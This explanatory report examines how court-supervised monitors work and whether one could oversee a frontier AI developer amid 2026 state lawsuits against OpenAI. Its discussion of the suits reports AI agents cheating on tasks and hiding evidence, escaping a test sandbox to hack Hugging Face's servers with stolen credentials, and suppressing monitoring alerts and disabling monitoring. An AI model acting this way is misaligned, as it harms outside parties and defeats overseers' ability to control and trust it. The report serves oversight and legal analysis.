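# Court-supervised monitors for frontier AI developers

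## What a court-supervised monitor does

A court-supervised monitor is an independent person or team that checks, under a judge's order, whether an organisation keeps its promises or obeys a court's instructions. The monitor inspects, interviews, measures and reports, while the judge keeps the power to decide and to punish. American courts have used monitors to oversee police reform and have also placed them inside technology companies. A committee of experts oversaw Microsoft after its antitrust case two decades ago, and in December 2025 a court ordered a similar committee for Google. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and asked the court to order it to test and develop its models safely, as Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The pending suit raises the question of whether a monitor could credibly oversee a frontier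 AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Monitors usually come with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and enters as a court order. *Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees*, a New York University Policing Project handbook by Barge, Friedman and McGough, contrasts this with an ordinary settlement. If a city breaks an ordinary settlement, the government must sue before a judge becomes involved, whereas a judge already oversees a consent decree and can hold a city that breaks it in contempt, which is a finding that it disobeyed a court order. A judge can also impose a monitor after a trial, without the defendant's agreement. A judge imposed Google's committee this way, so the order behind it is not a consent decree, though its terms are a useful model for one.

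### From complaint to appointment

In a police case, Justice Department lawyers first investigate whether there is a pattern of unlawful conduct. They ride along with officers, interview staff and review body-camera footage. If they find a pattern, the department typically publishes its findings and negotiates a remedy with the city. In Baltimore, as the court recounted in *United States v. Balt. Police Dep't* (2017), the government brought its complaint under four federal statutes, and the two sides jointly asked the judge to enter the decree they had negotiated. The judge approved the decree, along with the appointment of an independent monitor. Approval requires the judge's own review, because the law limits what a judge may order and whom a judge may appoint.

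A contested case takes much longer than a negotiated decree. The federal government and a group of states sued Google over its search business in October 2020. The court found Google liable in August 2024, held a second trial on remedies, and ordered a technical committee, a monitor made up of several technical experts, in December 2025, more than five years after the complaint. A negotiated decree can save both sides most of that time, which may be one reason for a developer to accept a monitor before any court has found it at fault.

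The parties usually propose candidates and the judge appoints the monitor. Under the City of Portland's police settlement, the judge considers two candidates after a hearing and public comment, and sends the parties to mediation for more names if neither is acceptable. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the Google case creates a five-member committee. The federal government, one group of states and Google each pick one member, and a majority of those three pick two more. The federal government's choice serves as chair. Either side can object to a member only for a lack of expertise or a conflict of interest. The court makes the appointments and can later remove a member who fails to act diligently.

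Courts also appoint special masters, officers who carry out part of the court's own work and are easily confused with monitors. Broadly, a special master helps the judge work out what the defendant must do, while a monitor checks whether the defendant does it. The litigation behind the *Order Appointing Katherine Mahoney as Monitor* (2015) involved both. In 2013 the court appointed a special master to oversee an injunction and help bring the case to a close. In March 2014 the special master reported what the parties had agreed on and recommended how to resolve the rest. After objections and a hearing, the court issued a detailed implementation plan in October 2014 and then turned to appointing a separate monitor. The special master in this case also did some monitoring, so the wording of an appointment order is a better guide to an officer's role than the title.

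### Who pays, and who gives instructions

The defendant normally pays for the monitor. Google must cover the fees of the committee's members, staff and consultants, and failure to pay promptly violates the judgment. If Google thinks a bill is unreasonable, it has to prove that to the court and place the disputed money in escrow in the meantime. Other orders give the defendant more control over the budget. Under the decree in one *Order of Reference*, the monitor needed approval from the defendants and the opposing lawyers before hiring an expert, and could go to the judge if the defendants unreasonably refused the money. In *Designing the Technical Committee*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute blueprint for the Google committee, Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn against case-by-case approval. They argue that nobody can predict when an investigation will need a specialist, so the committee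 should have an annual budget that it can reallocate.

The defendant pays the monitor but cannot direct it. A police monitor works only for the judge, and Barge and colleagues describe the monitor as the court's agent. The court appoints the members of the Google committee, but they sign service agreements with the plaintiffs, need the plaintiffs' approval to hire staff, and send their written reports to the plaintiffs, who then update the judge with the committee's input. In a decree over an AI developer, this drafting choice would determine whether the first to hear about a dangerous model is a neutral judge or an attorney general who is also the developer's opponent in court.

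### Plan, inspections, reports and disputes

A new monitor starts with a plan that sets out what the organisation must finish by when, and how the monitor will test it. The procurement notice for Portland's monitor on BidNet Direct allows 30 days from appointment to develop the plan, which the monitor then files with the court. Assessments follow twice a year. Decrees are often vague about how good performance has to be, and Barge and colleagues note that the monitor has to say what results would count as compliance. If a decree told a developer to test its models in "adequate" isolation, the monitor would be the first to define "adequate".

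Inspections come in two types. A compliance review checks whether a particular requirement has been met, such as whether investigation files contain the right documents. An outcome assessment measures whether the reforms are changing anything in practice. A police department could pass every compliance review while its officers use as much unlawful force as before, and an AI developer could complete every required test and still run unsafe systems. For its inspections, the Google committee may interview employees, copy documents, enter buildings, use any system that employees can use, and study source code and algorithms.

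Monitors also give advice while the work is going on. This saves time, since a department learns that a draft policy falls short before it has trained every officer on it. But a monitor who writes the policy is then poorly placed to judge it. Barge and colleagues offer no formula for how much help to give and leave monitors to keep adjusting the amount.

The Google committee reports to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years and every six months after that, but it must tell them immediately if it has reason to suspect a violation or an attempt at evasion. Disputes start informally. When a third party complains to Google's internal compliance officer, the company has 30 days to resolve or reject the complaint. When a complaint goes to the committee, the committee investigates, meets the compliance officer and proposes a cure. If the plaintiffs then go to court, they can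 use the committee's reports as evidence, but nobody can make its members testify. Similarly, under *Sample Appointment Order 3*, a monitor who cannot resolve a problem within 30 days may file a report with the parties' lawyers, and the lawyers, rather than the monitor, may seek enforcement.

Monitors do not give orders. They do not run the organisation, hire or fire its staff, or decide when the decree should end. They also may not add obligations, even when they find a serious problem that the decree does not mention. This last limit would matter a great deal at an AI developer. If the decree had no term about training, a monitor who became convinced that a training run was dangerous would have no basis for finding the developer non-compliant.

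A police decree typically ends when the city has complied in practice for a set period and the judge agrees. Critics of monitorships worry about how long that takes. The Department of Justice's *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021) introduced principles for monitors over state and local governments. According to the department's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Announces Results of Monitor Review*, these included fixed terms that only a judge could renew and a hearing on termination after no more than five years. The Google judgment runs for six years unless the court shortens or extends it. For four years after it expires, a plaintiff with evidence of an earlier violation can ask the court to reinstate Google's obligations for at least four more years.

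### Monitors, assessors, auditors and regulators

Several other kinds of outsiders inspect companies, and people often call them monitors too. They differ most in what happens when the company fails to comply.

Some monitors work under a deferred prosecution agreement, a contract in which a prosecutor holds off criminal charges while the company meets certain conditions. If the company breaks the agreement, the prosecutor can go ahead with the charges. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (May 2025) covers monitors under both these agreements and guilty pleas. A summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), highlights the memorandum's new limits on cost and its requirement for regular meetings between the company, the monitor and the prosecutors. Judges are more involved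 with monitors under guilty pleas, and the policy in Assefi's *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (2025) covers cases in which prosecutors only recommend a candidate to the court.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can issue administrative orders without going to a judge. Its privacy and data security orders often require a company to hire an outside assessor, who reports periodically on the company's safeguards. If the company violates the order, the agency cannot fine it directly. The government has to sue for civil penalties in federal court, and a judge becomes involved only then.

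A private auditor has the weakest position because its authority comes from a contract with the company it audits. It can withhold its approval or resign, but it cannot punish anyone. The company's customers might sue over a broken contract, and the authorities might sue if the company misled the public about the results. Legislation could give audits more force. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. The statute would then determine who had the power to punish.

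Regulators have the broadest powers. A statute gives a regulator authority over a whole industry, and usually lets it write general rules and either impose penalties itself or ask a court for them. A monitor deals with one defendant and one order, so a monitor at OpenAI would have no say over its competitors. OpenAI's spokesperson made a related point about California's suit, telling the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that it appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

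Even without a court-supervised monitor, OpenAI already has some official oversight. When it restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose offices check on the company every quarter. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media, in *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025), that she would sue if she had to. Under a consent decree, the case would already be open, so she could go straight to the judge without filing a new lawsuit.

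### The decisions a monitor would watch

At a frontier AI developer, the decisions that matter for safety concern training, evaluation and deployment.

During training, the developer decides whether to start, continue or pause a run. Suppose checks halfway through a run show that the model has learned to cheat on its tasks and hide the evidence, as California alleges OpenAI's models have done. The developer could carry on and try to correct the behaviour later, go back to an earlier version, or stop. A monitor would check whether the developer followed the decree's rule for that situation.

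An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The developer chooses what to test for and how securely to contain the model during it. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be isolated, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. California calls this "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The damage happened during a test, so a monitor who examined only finished products could not have prevented it.

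Deployment covers both public release and internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before public release. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites an October 2026 OpenAI disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A court-supervised monitor would want to know who had approved the agents' use, what access they had, and whether they kept it after the problem was discovered.

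Police monitoring is an imperfect guide to decisions like these. Barge and colleagues explain that a police monitor mostly reviews past incidents for patterns and does not expect perfection from every officer. That suits a department with thousands of encounters a year. A developer makes far fewer decisions to start a major training run or release a new model, and a single failure of containment can harm outsiders before any pattern emerges.

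### What makes a monitor credible

A monitor of an AI developer is credible if it can understand what the developer is doing, see the evidence itself, report in time, and bring about change. Each of these abilities is of little use without the others. For example, a team of excellent engineers can do little if the developer chooses which records they see, or if they have full access but report after the model's release.

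The blueprint by Arnao and colleagues gives some support for this test. They attribute the success of the Microsoft committee largely to its deep access: it had a presence in the company's offices, could interview employees and read source code, and had authority to test products. They also want hands-on engineers on the Google committee, because someone has to be able to recognize false claims that a change is technically impossible. They would presume that any core operational dispute lasting longer than 30 days is a problem. Their contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, companies with a commercial interest in strict enforcement against Google, so their account of what worked at Microsoft is not neutral. It does explain how access and expertise helped the committee turn broad legal language into measurable benchmarks.

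A monitor can bring about change without the power to give orders. The developer will often fix a problem once the monitor points it out, if only to avoid a hearing. If the developer refuses, the monitor needs a term in the decree that covers the problem, a plaintiff willing to go to court, and a judge who can act while the developer's decision can still be reversed.

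## How a lawsuit could lead to a monitor

Judges have far more freedom to appoint a monitor when both sides agree than when the defendant objects, so a lawsuit against a frontier AI developer is much more likely to lead to a monitor if the developer is willing to settle.

### What the parties can agree to

The leading case on the reach of consent decrees is *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986). An organisation of Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued Cleveland for discrimination in promotions, and the city settled by agreeing to reserve some promotions for minority candidates. The firefighters' union objected, citing a provision of federal civil rights law that limited what a court could order for people who had not personally suffered discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this provision did not apply to a decree the city had accepted. Because the city's duties came from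 its own agreement, the decree could require more than a judge could have ordered after a trial.

An AI developer could accept terms that no statute requires. For example, it could promise to show a monitor its unreleased models or to pause a training run when a test result crosses a set threshold. The plaintiff would not have to prove a legal right to either.

The Supreme Court also requires a decree to resolve a dispute the court has the power to hear, stay within the general scope of the complaint, and further the aims of the law behind the complaint. The parties cannot agree to break that law or impose duties on anyone who has not consented. The union in Cleveland had a right to be heard, but it could not block a settlement between the other two sides.

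Because of these limits, the wording of the complaint matters even if the case settles. If a state sues over unsafe testing, a decree can cover how the developer contains its models during tests. But a judge might refuse to approve terms about training runs if the state sued only over a chatbot's effect on teenagers, even if the developer agreed to those terms.

### What a judge can impose

Without an agreement between the parties, a federal judge usually looks to Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers special masters. The rule allows a master to perform any duties the parties consent to. If they do not consent, the judge needs a specific justification, which for work before or after trial is that the court's own judges cannot handle the matter effectively and on time. The judge must hear the parties before appointing a master, define the master's duties in writing,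 and decide afresh any finding a party objects to. When the federal judiciary revised the rule in 2003, the drafters noted that a master could help enforce a complex decree, particularly against a party that had resisted it.

Two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., show how far a judge can go. The first, *United States v. Microsoft* (1998), arose from an earlier consent decree on how Microsoft licensed Windows. The Justice Department accused the company of violating the decree by requiring computer manufacturers to take its web browser with Windows 95. The trial judge referred the dispute to Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, to propose findings of fact and conclusions of law. Microsoft objected, and the appeals court cancelled the referral. The case was technically complicated, but the central question was what the decree meant, and the appeals court thought the judge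 should decide that.

A judge supervising an AI developer would also be tempted to leave the hard decisions to the monitor. If a decree required "adequate" isolation during tests and a model escaped anyway, a monitor could reconstruct how the model got out and explain which protections were missing. Unless the developer had agreed otherwise, the judge would still have to decide whether those facts amounted to a violation.

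The second decision, *Cobell v. Norton* (2003), dealt with a monitor more directly. Native American account holders had sued the Interior Department for mismanaging money it held in trust for them. In 2001 the trial judge appointed a monitor for a year with the department's consent, then extended the appointment after the department had withdrawn its consent. The monitor could investigate all of the department's efforts to reform its handling of the trust and report to the judge. The appeals court struck down the extended appointment. It distinguished this broad assignment from the work of monitors who check compliance with a decree, and thought the monitor had become something like a party to the case.

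*Cobell* rested partly on the separation of powers, because a judge's agent was working inside an executive department. That concern does not apply when the defendant is a private company. But *Cobell* also rested on the ordinary role of a court in a dispute between two sides, which applies to OpenAI as much as to the Interior Department. If a judge imposed a monitor on a developer, it would be legally much safer to ask whether the company had followed a specific paragraph of the order than to ask for a general report on whether its research was safe.

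Microsoft's history shows the difference that consent makes. The company successfully opposed a special master in 1998, but accepted a technical committee a few years later when it settled the next antitrust case.

### The rules in state courts

The pending state suits against OpenAI are in state courts, which have their own rules. State judges may find *Local No. 93* or *Cobell* persuasive, but neither decision controls what they can do under state law.

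Section 17203 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of the state's Unfair Competition Law, lets a court make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair business practice, "including the appointment of a receiver". The state could argue that a court that can appoint a receiver, who takes control of property or even a whole business, can also appoint a monitor, who only watches and reports. OpenAI could reply that the section covers only necessary orders, and that a clear injunction with penalties would be enough.

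California's nuisance law offers a second route. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, and under the state's Civil Code an authorised public officer can sue to have it abated (ended or cleaned up). Abatement can take a long time. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier. The companies had to pay into a fund to make homes safe, and the appeals court told the trial judge to hold a hearing on a suitable receiver for the fund.

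California judges can also appoint referees, the state's closest equivalent to special masters. Under section 638 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the parties can agree to send any issue to a referee. Section 639 allows referrals without the parties' agreement, but only for a much narrower set of tasks, such as examining long accounts and settling disputes over the exchange of evidence. Neither task resembles monitoring a company for several years, so a judge who wanted to impose a monitor on OpenAI would probably rely on section 17203 or the power to abate a nuisance.

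If the parties settle, a California judge still has to review their agreement. The state's supreme court held in *California State Automobile Association v. Superior Court* (1990) that a judge may reject an agreed judgment that is contrary to public policy or rests on a mistake of law.

### A recent example from New Mexico

New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows how far a state judge may go against a large technology company. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that Judge Bryan Biedscheid found in August that the company had created a public nuisance by harming children. Over Meta's opposition, he issued a five-year decree that limits teenagers' monthly use of the platforms, restricts notifications and contact with adults, and requires safeguards for AI chatbots.

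Meta had argued that its platforms were not a public nuisance because they did not infringe a right that everyone shares, such as the use of clean air or water. It also pointed out that young people use other companies' platforms. The judge compared the harm to factory pollution that spreads beyond the factory's land. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund* quotes his finding that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing cause" of the state's teen mental health crisis. On this reasoning, a court can order a defendant to reduce a harm even if the defendant is not its only source.

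New Mexico asked for an independent monitor in its case against Meta. KANW's account of the ruling, *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026), mentions written reports every six months on Meta's compliance, but no monitor. Self-reporting is much weaker than an inspection because the company chooses what to describe.

The case also shows how long a contested lawsuit can take. New Mexico filed it in 2023. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026), a jury trial ran from February to March 2026, and a second trial without a jury followed in May. Meta has said it will appeal. In KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), Attorney General Raúl Torrez estimates that the appeal could take "months, if not years". An AI developer could train and release several generations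 of models in that time.

### California's suit

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately left out or removed protections that its released models have. The state's main example is the July attack on Hugging Face. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

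The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance. In California, unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises the nuisance argument as being that the danger to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society from unsafe tests.

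California is seeking injunctions, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The requests reported by International Business Times UK do not include a monitor or an auditor. A monitor is still possible because section 17203 is broad and the parties could add one in a settlement.

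The penalties alone would put little pressure on OpenAI. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, while Florida has put OpenAI's valuation at over $850 billion. A court could instead count, for example, misleading statements or the people who saw them. In New Mexico the jury found 75,000 violations and set the penalty at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. But even a sum of that size would probably matter less to OpenAI than an order restricting how it develops models, so the injunction is the state's main bargaining tool.

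OpenAI denies that it has ignored the problem. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that, since the Hugging Face incident, the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. These steps could help OpenAI argue that an injunction is unnecessary. They could also help California, because a judge may find it easier to order a company to keep doing something it already does than to design a new safety programme.

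When International Business Times UK reported on the case in November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law or created a nuisance.

### Florida's suit and its motion to stop new models

Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, naming both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is mostly about ChatGPT. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe and reliable while it encouraged suicide, assisted mass shooters, and collected data from children without their parents' consent. The ten counts include violations of the state's consumer protection law, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance.

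The state asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a permanent injunction against these practices. It did not ask for a monitor or an auditor. It did not ask the court to control how OpenAI trains future models, although it accused the company of failing to test ChatGPT adequately.

The first dispute was about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on July 2. As Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* explains, the company argued that the claim about children's data depended on a federal privacy law and therefore belonged there. Florida replied that it had sued only under state law, and accused OpenAI of seeking delay. A federal judge sent the case back to state court about ten weeks after OpenAI moved it, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State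 Court* (2026) reported on September 10.

On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before any trial. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), the state now wants OpenAI to stop developing new AI models without independent third-party safety guardrails and approval. It also wants OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, warn users of the risks at every login, and stop the chatbot from using first-person language.

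The request for third-party approval is the closest any of the states has come to asking for a monitor, but the third party would have more power than a monitor. It could stop OpenAI from developing a model by withholding approval, whereas Google's technical committee can inspect and report but has no say over whether Google may build a product. WPTV's list of requests doesn't specify who would choose the third party or what standard it would apply. If the court left those questions to OpenAI, the company could pick a friendly reviewer. If the court answered them itself before trial and over OpenAI's objection, it would come close to what the appeals courts rejected in *Microsoft* and *Cobell*. Florida's civil rules generally require the parties' consent before a judge refers a matter to a magistrate, the state's nearest equivalent to a special master.

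Florida has two main arguments for acting quickly. First, the state says that when a statute expressly allows it to seek an injunction, it only has to show that it is likely to win, not that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Second, it argues that OpenAI has already endorsed the idea. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council a few days earlier that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that the models will stay under human control. State lawyers wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes this line along with the state's evidence of further hacking by OpenAI's agents.

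The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can sincerely want every developer to slow down and still object to a court order that slows only its own work. OpenAI replied along these lines. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company said it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reports that it also offered to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide policies. The judge had not yet decided the motion when FOX 13 covered it.

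The motion also doesn't match the complaint. Florida filed its complaint in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and asked for relief over the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT. A temporary injunction normally protects a plaintiff's ability to get what it has asked for in the main case. OpenAI can argue that a ban on developing new models has little to do with a case about an existing chatbot. Florida could fix this by amending its complaint to include the escaped agents.

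### The eight suits filed in October

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They coordinated their filings but brought them in their own state courts, so there are eight cases before eight judges. All eight accuse the company of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance, according to the Reuters story in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Some of the legal grounds vary by state. Nebraska, for example, also relies on a state law about the design of online services for children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

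The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want OpenAI to give up profits it made from young users who were harmed. Some want it to delete personal data that it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. The states also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Press accounts of the suits mention no request for a monitor or an auditor.

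The demand about self-improving models would be very hard to enforce as it stands. A judge can hold a company in contempt only for disobeying a clear order, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values. It is also unclear what counts as a self-improving model. OpenAI uses AI systems to write code and assist with research, so a broad reading could cover much of its current work. A workable order would have to name particular tests, results and consequences. Someone with technical knowledge would then have to check the results, which is a job for a monitor, though the states have apparently not asked for one.

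Pusateri said that OpenAI had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them, but acknowledged that no system is perfect. The company also offered to work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Geo News noted the day after the filings that no court had established the allegations. In December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) described the suits as a decision by the eight attorneys general not to wait for federal AI rules.

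### The federal investigation and a private suit

The Federal Trade Commission has also issued civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents, written answers or testimony. The agency can send them before it has accused anyone of wrongdoing. It uses them to gather information rather than to seek a remedy, so they don't include a request for a monitor.

An investigation could still lead to a monitor. If the agency concluded that a developer had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, it could negotiate an administrative order that requires an outside assessor, or it could sue for an injunction in federal court and settle the case there. Only the settlement in court would produce a court-supervised monitor. Because the court's order would be based on federal law, it would also raise fewer doubts than an order in the state suits about whether it applied nationwide.

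Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit group, has reportedly brought its own suit. Private plaintiffs generally have a harder time with such suits than attorneys general do. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, for instance, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. To sue over a public nuisance, it must have suffered an injury different from the harm to the general public. A group worried about future catastrophes would struggle to meet either requirement, but a company whose servers OpenAI's agents had damaged might meet both.

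### Whether the claims reach training and testing

States wrote their consumer protection laws for the sale of goods and services, but developers train and test a model before they have anything to sell. The simplest way to apply these laws to training and testing is through what a developer tells its customers. California has done this by alleging that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

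That theory is fairly easy to understand and prove, but its remedy is limited. A court can order a company to correct a false statement, but OpenAI could comply by promising less and continue testing its models as before. Under this theory, a developer with a detailed public safety policy would also be easier to sue than one that published nothing, which is a perverse result for anyone who wants developers to be open.

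A claim that the testing itself is unfair would support stronger orders. Florida cites a common test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Harm from an escaped agent fits the avoidance requirement well, since the owner of a hacked server has no say in how OpenAI runs its tests. But the test refers to consumers, and Hugging Face was harmed as the target of an attack, not as a buyer of ChatGPT. California's law is broader because it also covers practices that violate other laws. If OpenAI's conduct broke a law against unauthorised access to computers, California could try to base an unfair competition claim on that violation.

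Nuisance law may fit AI developers' own testing better than it fits chatbots. Some courts have refused to apply it to products a company no longer controls. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. OpenAI's agents were running in its own research environment when they attacked Hugging Face, which is closer to the traditional nuisance case of a factory whose smoke drifts over a town.

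OpenAI would still have a good argument that breaking into Hugging Face's servers was a private wrong, for which Hugging Face can sue, and that no public right was involved. California answers that any product or service connected to the internet could be at risk in a future incident. The strength of this answer depends on the other 80 or so incidents. The risk to the public looks speculative if most of them were harmless and stayed inside OpenAI's systems, but they look much more like an ongoing nuisance if many reached outsiders, as several of the examples in California's complaint did.

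An order to abate a nuisance can address only the nuisance, so even a complete victory would not let the court supervise all of OpenAI's research. If the nuisance is that agents escape during tests, a judge could order better isolation, continuous logging, prompt reporting of escapes and perhaps a pause in certain tests until the repairs are complete. A judge would find it harder to justify restricting which capabilities OpenAI may train into a model that never leaves a secure environment. A developer could agree to such a restriction in a settlement, but a court probably would not impose one after a trial.

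Federal law also limits what a court can order. The judge in New Mexico repeatedly cited the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, as reasons he could not order changes to Meta's algorithm or to features such as infinite scroll. The New Mexico Department of Justice explained in a briefing that the state had deliberately sued Meta over the design of its products rather than as a publisher, but the state still did not get everything it wanted. Florida's request to stop ChatGPT from speaking in the first person would invite a similar free speech objection. An order to keep hacking agents inside a sandbox is much less open to that objection, because it regulates unauthorised access to computers rather than what a chatbot may tell its users.

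### Whether one state can govern company-wide research

The order against Meta applies only to children in New Mexico (Education Week, *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards*, 2026). Meta can probably tell well enough which users are in the state from their internet addresses, so it can run one version of Instagram in New Mexico and another in Texas.

OpenAI could withhold a finished model from Florida alone, but it cannot divide training by state. Developers train a model once and then offer it to users everywhere, so a Florida order to stop developing new models would keep those models from users worldwide. Orders about internal testing could not be limited to one state either.

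California has the strongest claim to issue such an order. OpenAI's main offices are in San Francisco, and a court with authority over a company can generally order it to change what it does elsewhere. The state is also regulating the alleged danger at its source rather than a business based elsewhere. OpenAI could still argue that one state should not set the terms of national commerce. The U.S. Supreme Court made this type of argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

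Florida's position is weaker. The state bases the court's authority over OpenAI on the company's activities directed at Florida and the use of ChatGPT there. That is a reasonable basis for claims about Florida users, but a much less obvious one for claims about an experiment in OpenAI's research environment that damaged a company outside Florida. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that California courts could not hear claims against an out-of-state drug company from people who had neither bought nor taken its drug in California. The eight states that sued in October would face the same difficulty with their demand about self-improving models. Altman has also reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him personally.

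Orders from different courts could also conflict. If ten states sued in ten courts, one judge might require third-party approval before training, another might require proof of alignment, and a third might find the evidence too weak to justify any order. OpenAI would have to satisfy the strictest judge on every point or risk contempt. If each court appointed its own monitor, the company could have to explain the same training run to several teams with different instructions.

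A joint settlement would avoid most of these problems. Meta has reached one with 52 attorneys general. Its payments and most of its terms are spread over ten years, while the order that New Mexico won by going to trial alone lasts five, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs*. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general, which Tom's Hardware reports sent OpenAI subpoenas in June, could negotiate a similar settlement with the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has bargained with OpenAI before, and said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions on safety.

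In a settlement, OpenAI could waive its objections to a court's authority and accept obligations that cover its research wherever it takes place. The states could file the decree in San Francisco, with one monitor reporting to one judge, and dismiss their other cases. OpenAI might prefer one predictable set of rules to the prospect of winning in some states and losing in others. But the states would have to give up their separate demands, and those that sued over harm to children may not want to accept promises about containment and testing instead.

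## Who could do the job: expertise and independence

A monitor for a frontier AI developer would need a team from several professions, because training, testing and deployment can go wrong in ways that only some specialists would notice.

To review how a developer trains its models, the team needs machine-learning engineers who have run large training jobs. If the developer tried to train a model to stop cheating on its tasks, these engineers could compare saved versions of the model and read the training records to tell whether the cheating had stopped or had only become harder to detect.

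Testing calls for a wider mix of people. A specialist in evaluation design can judge whether a low score means that a model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. A biosecurity expert can judge, as most engineers cannot, whether a model's answers would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Security engineers have to check whether the test environment would contain the model. Arnao and colleagues recommend two kinds of security specialist in their blueprint for the Google committee, one to audit companies against established standards and one to work on the mathematics of privacy. An AI monitor could pair auditors who check access permissions and logs with engineers who know how to break into systems.

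Deployment decisions also depend on how the company is run. Safety managers at airlines and nuclear plants ask who has the authority to stop an operation and whether a junior employee's warning reaches that person. An AI monitor would ask the same questions about a release date or an agent with access to internal systems. It would also need lawyers to interpret the decree and collect evidence in a form a judge can use.

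### One lawyer or a technical committee

Courts often appoint one senior lawyer, who hires consultants when a technical question comes up. A lawyer can start quickly and knows how to interview witnesses and treat both sides fairly. But the lawyer has to recognise when to call an expert and what to ask. A lawyer who reads that a model "passed" its containment test may see no reason to hire anyone. If two consultants disagree about the test, the lawyer must choose between them without being able to check their work. On a technical committee, the people who sign the report can examine the evidence themselves.

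Apple's e-books case is a well-known example of the single-lawyer model. In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. She ordered the company to accept an outside monitor, and in October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to review its antitrust policies and training. Bromwich did not specialise in antitrust, so he brought in a lawyer who practised it.

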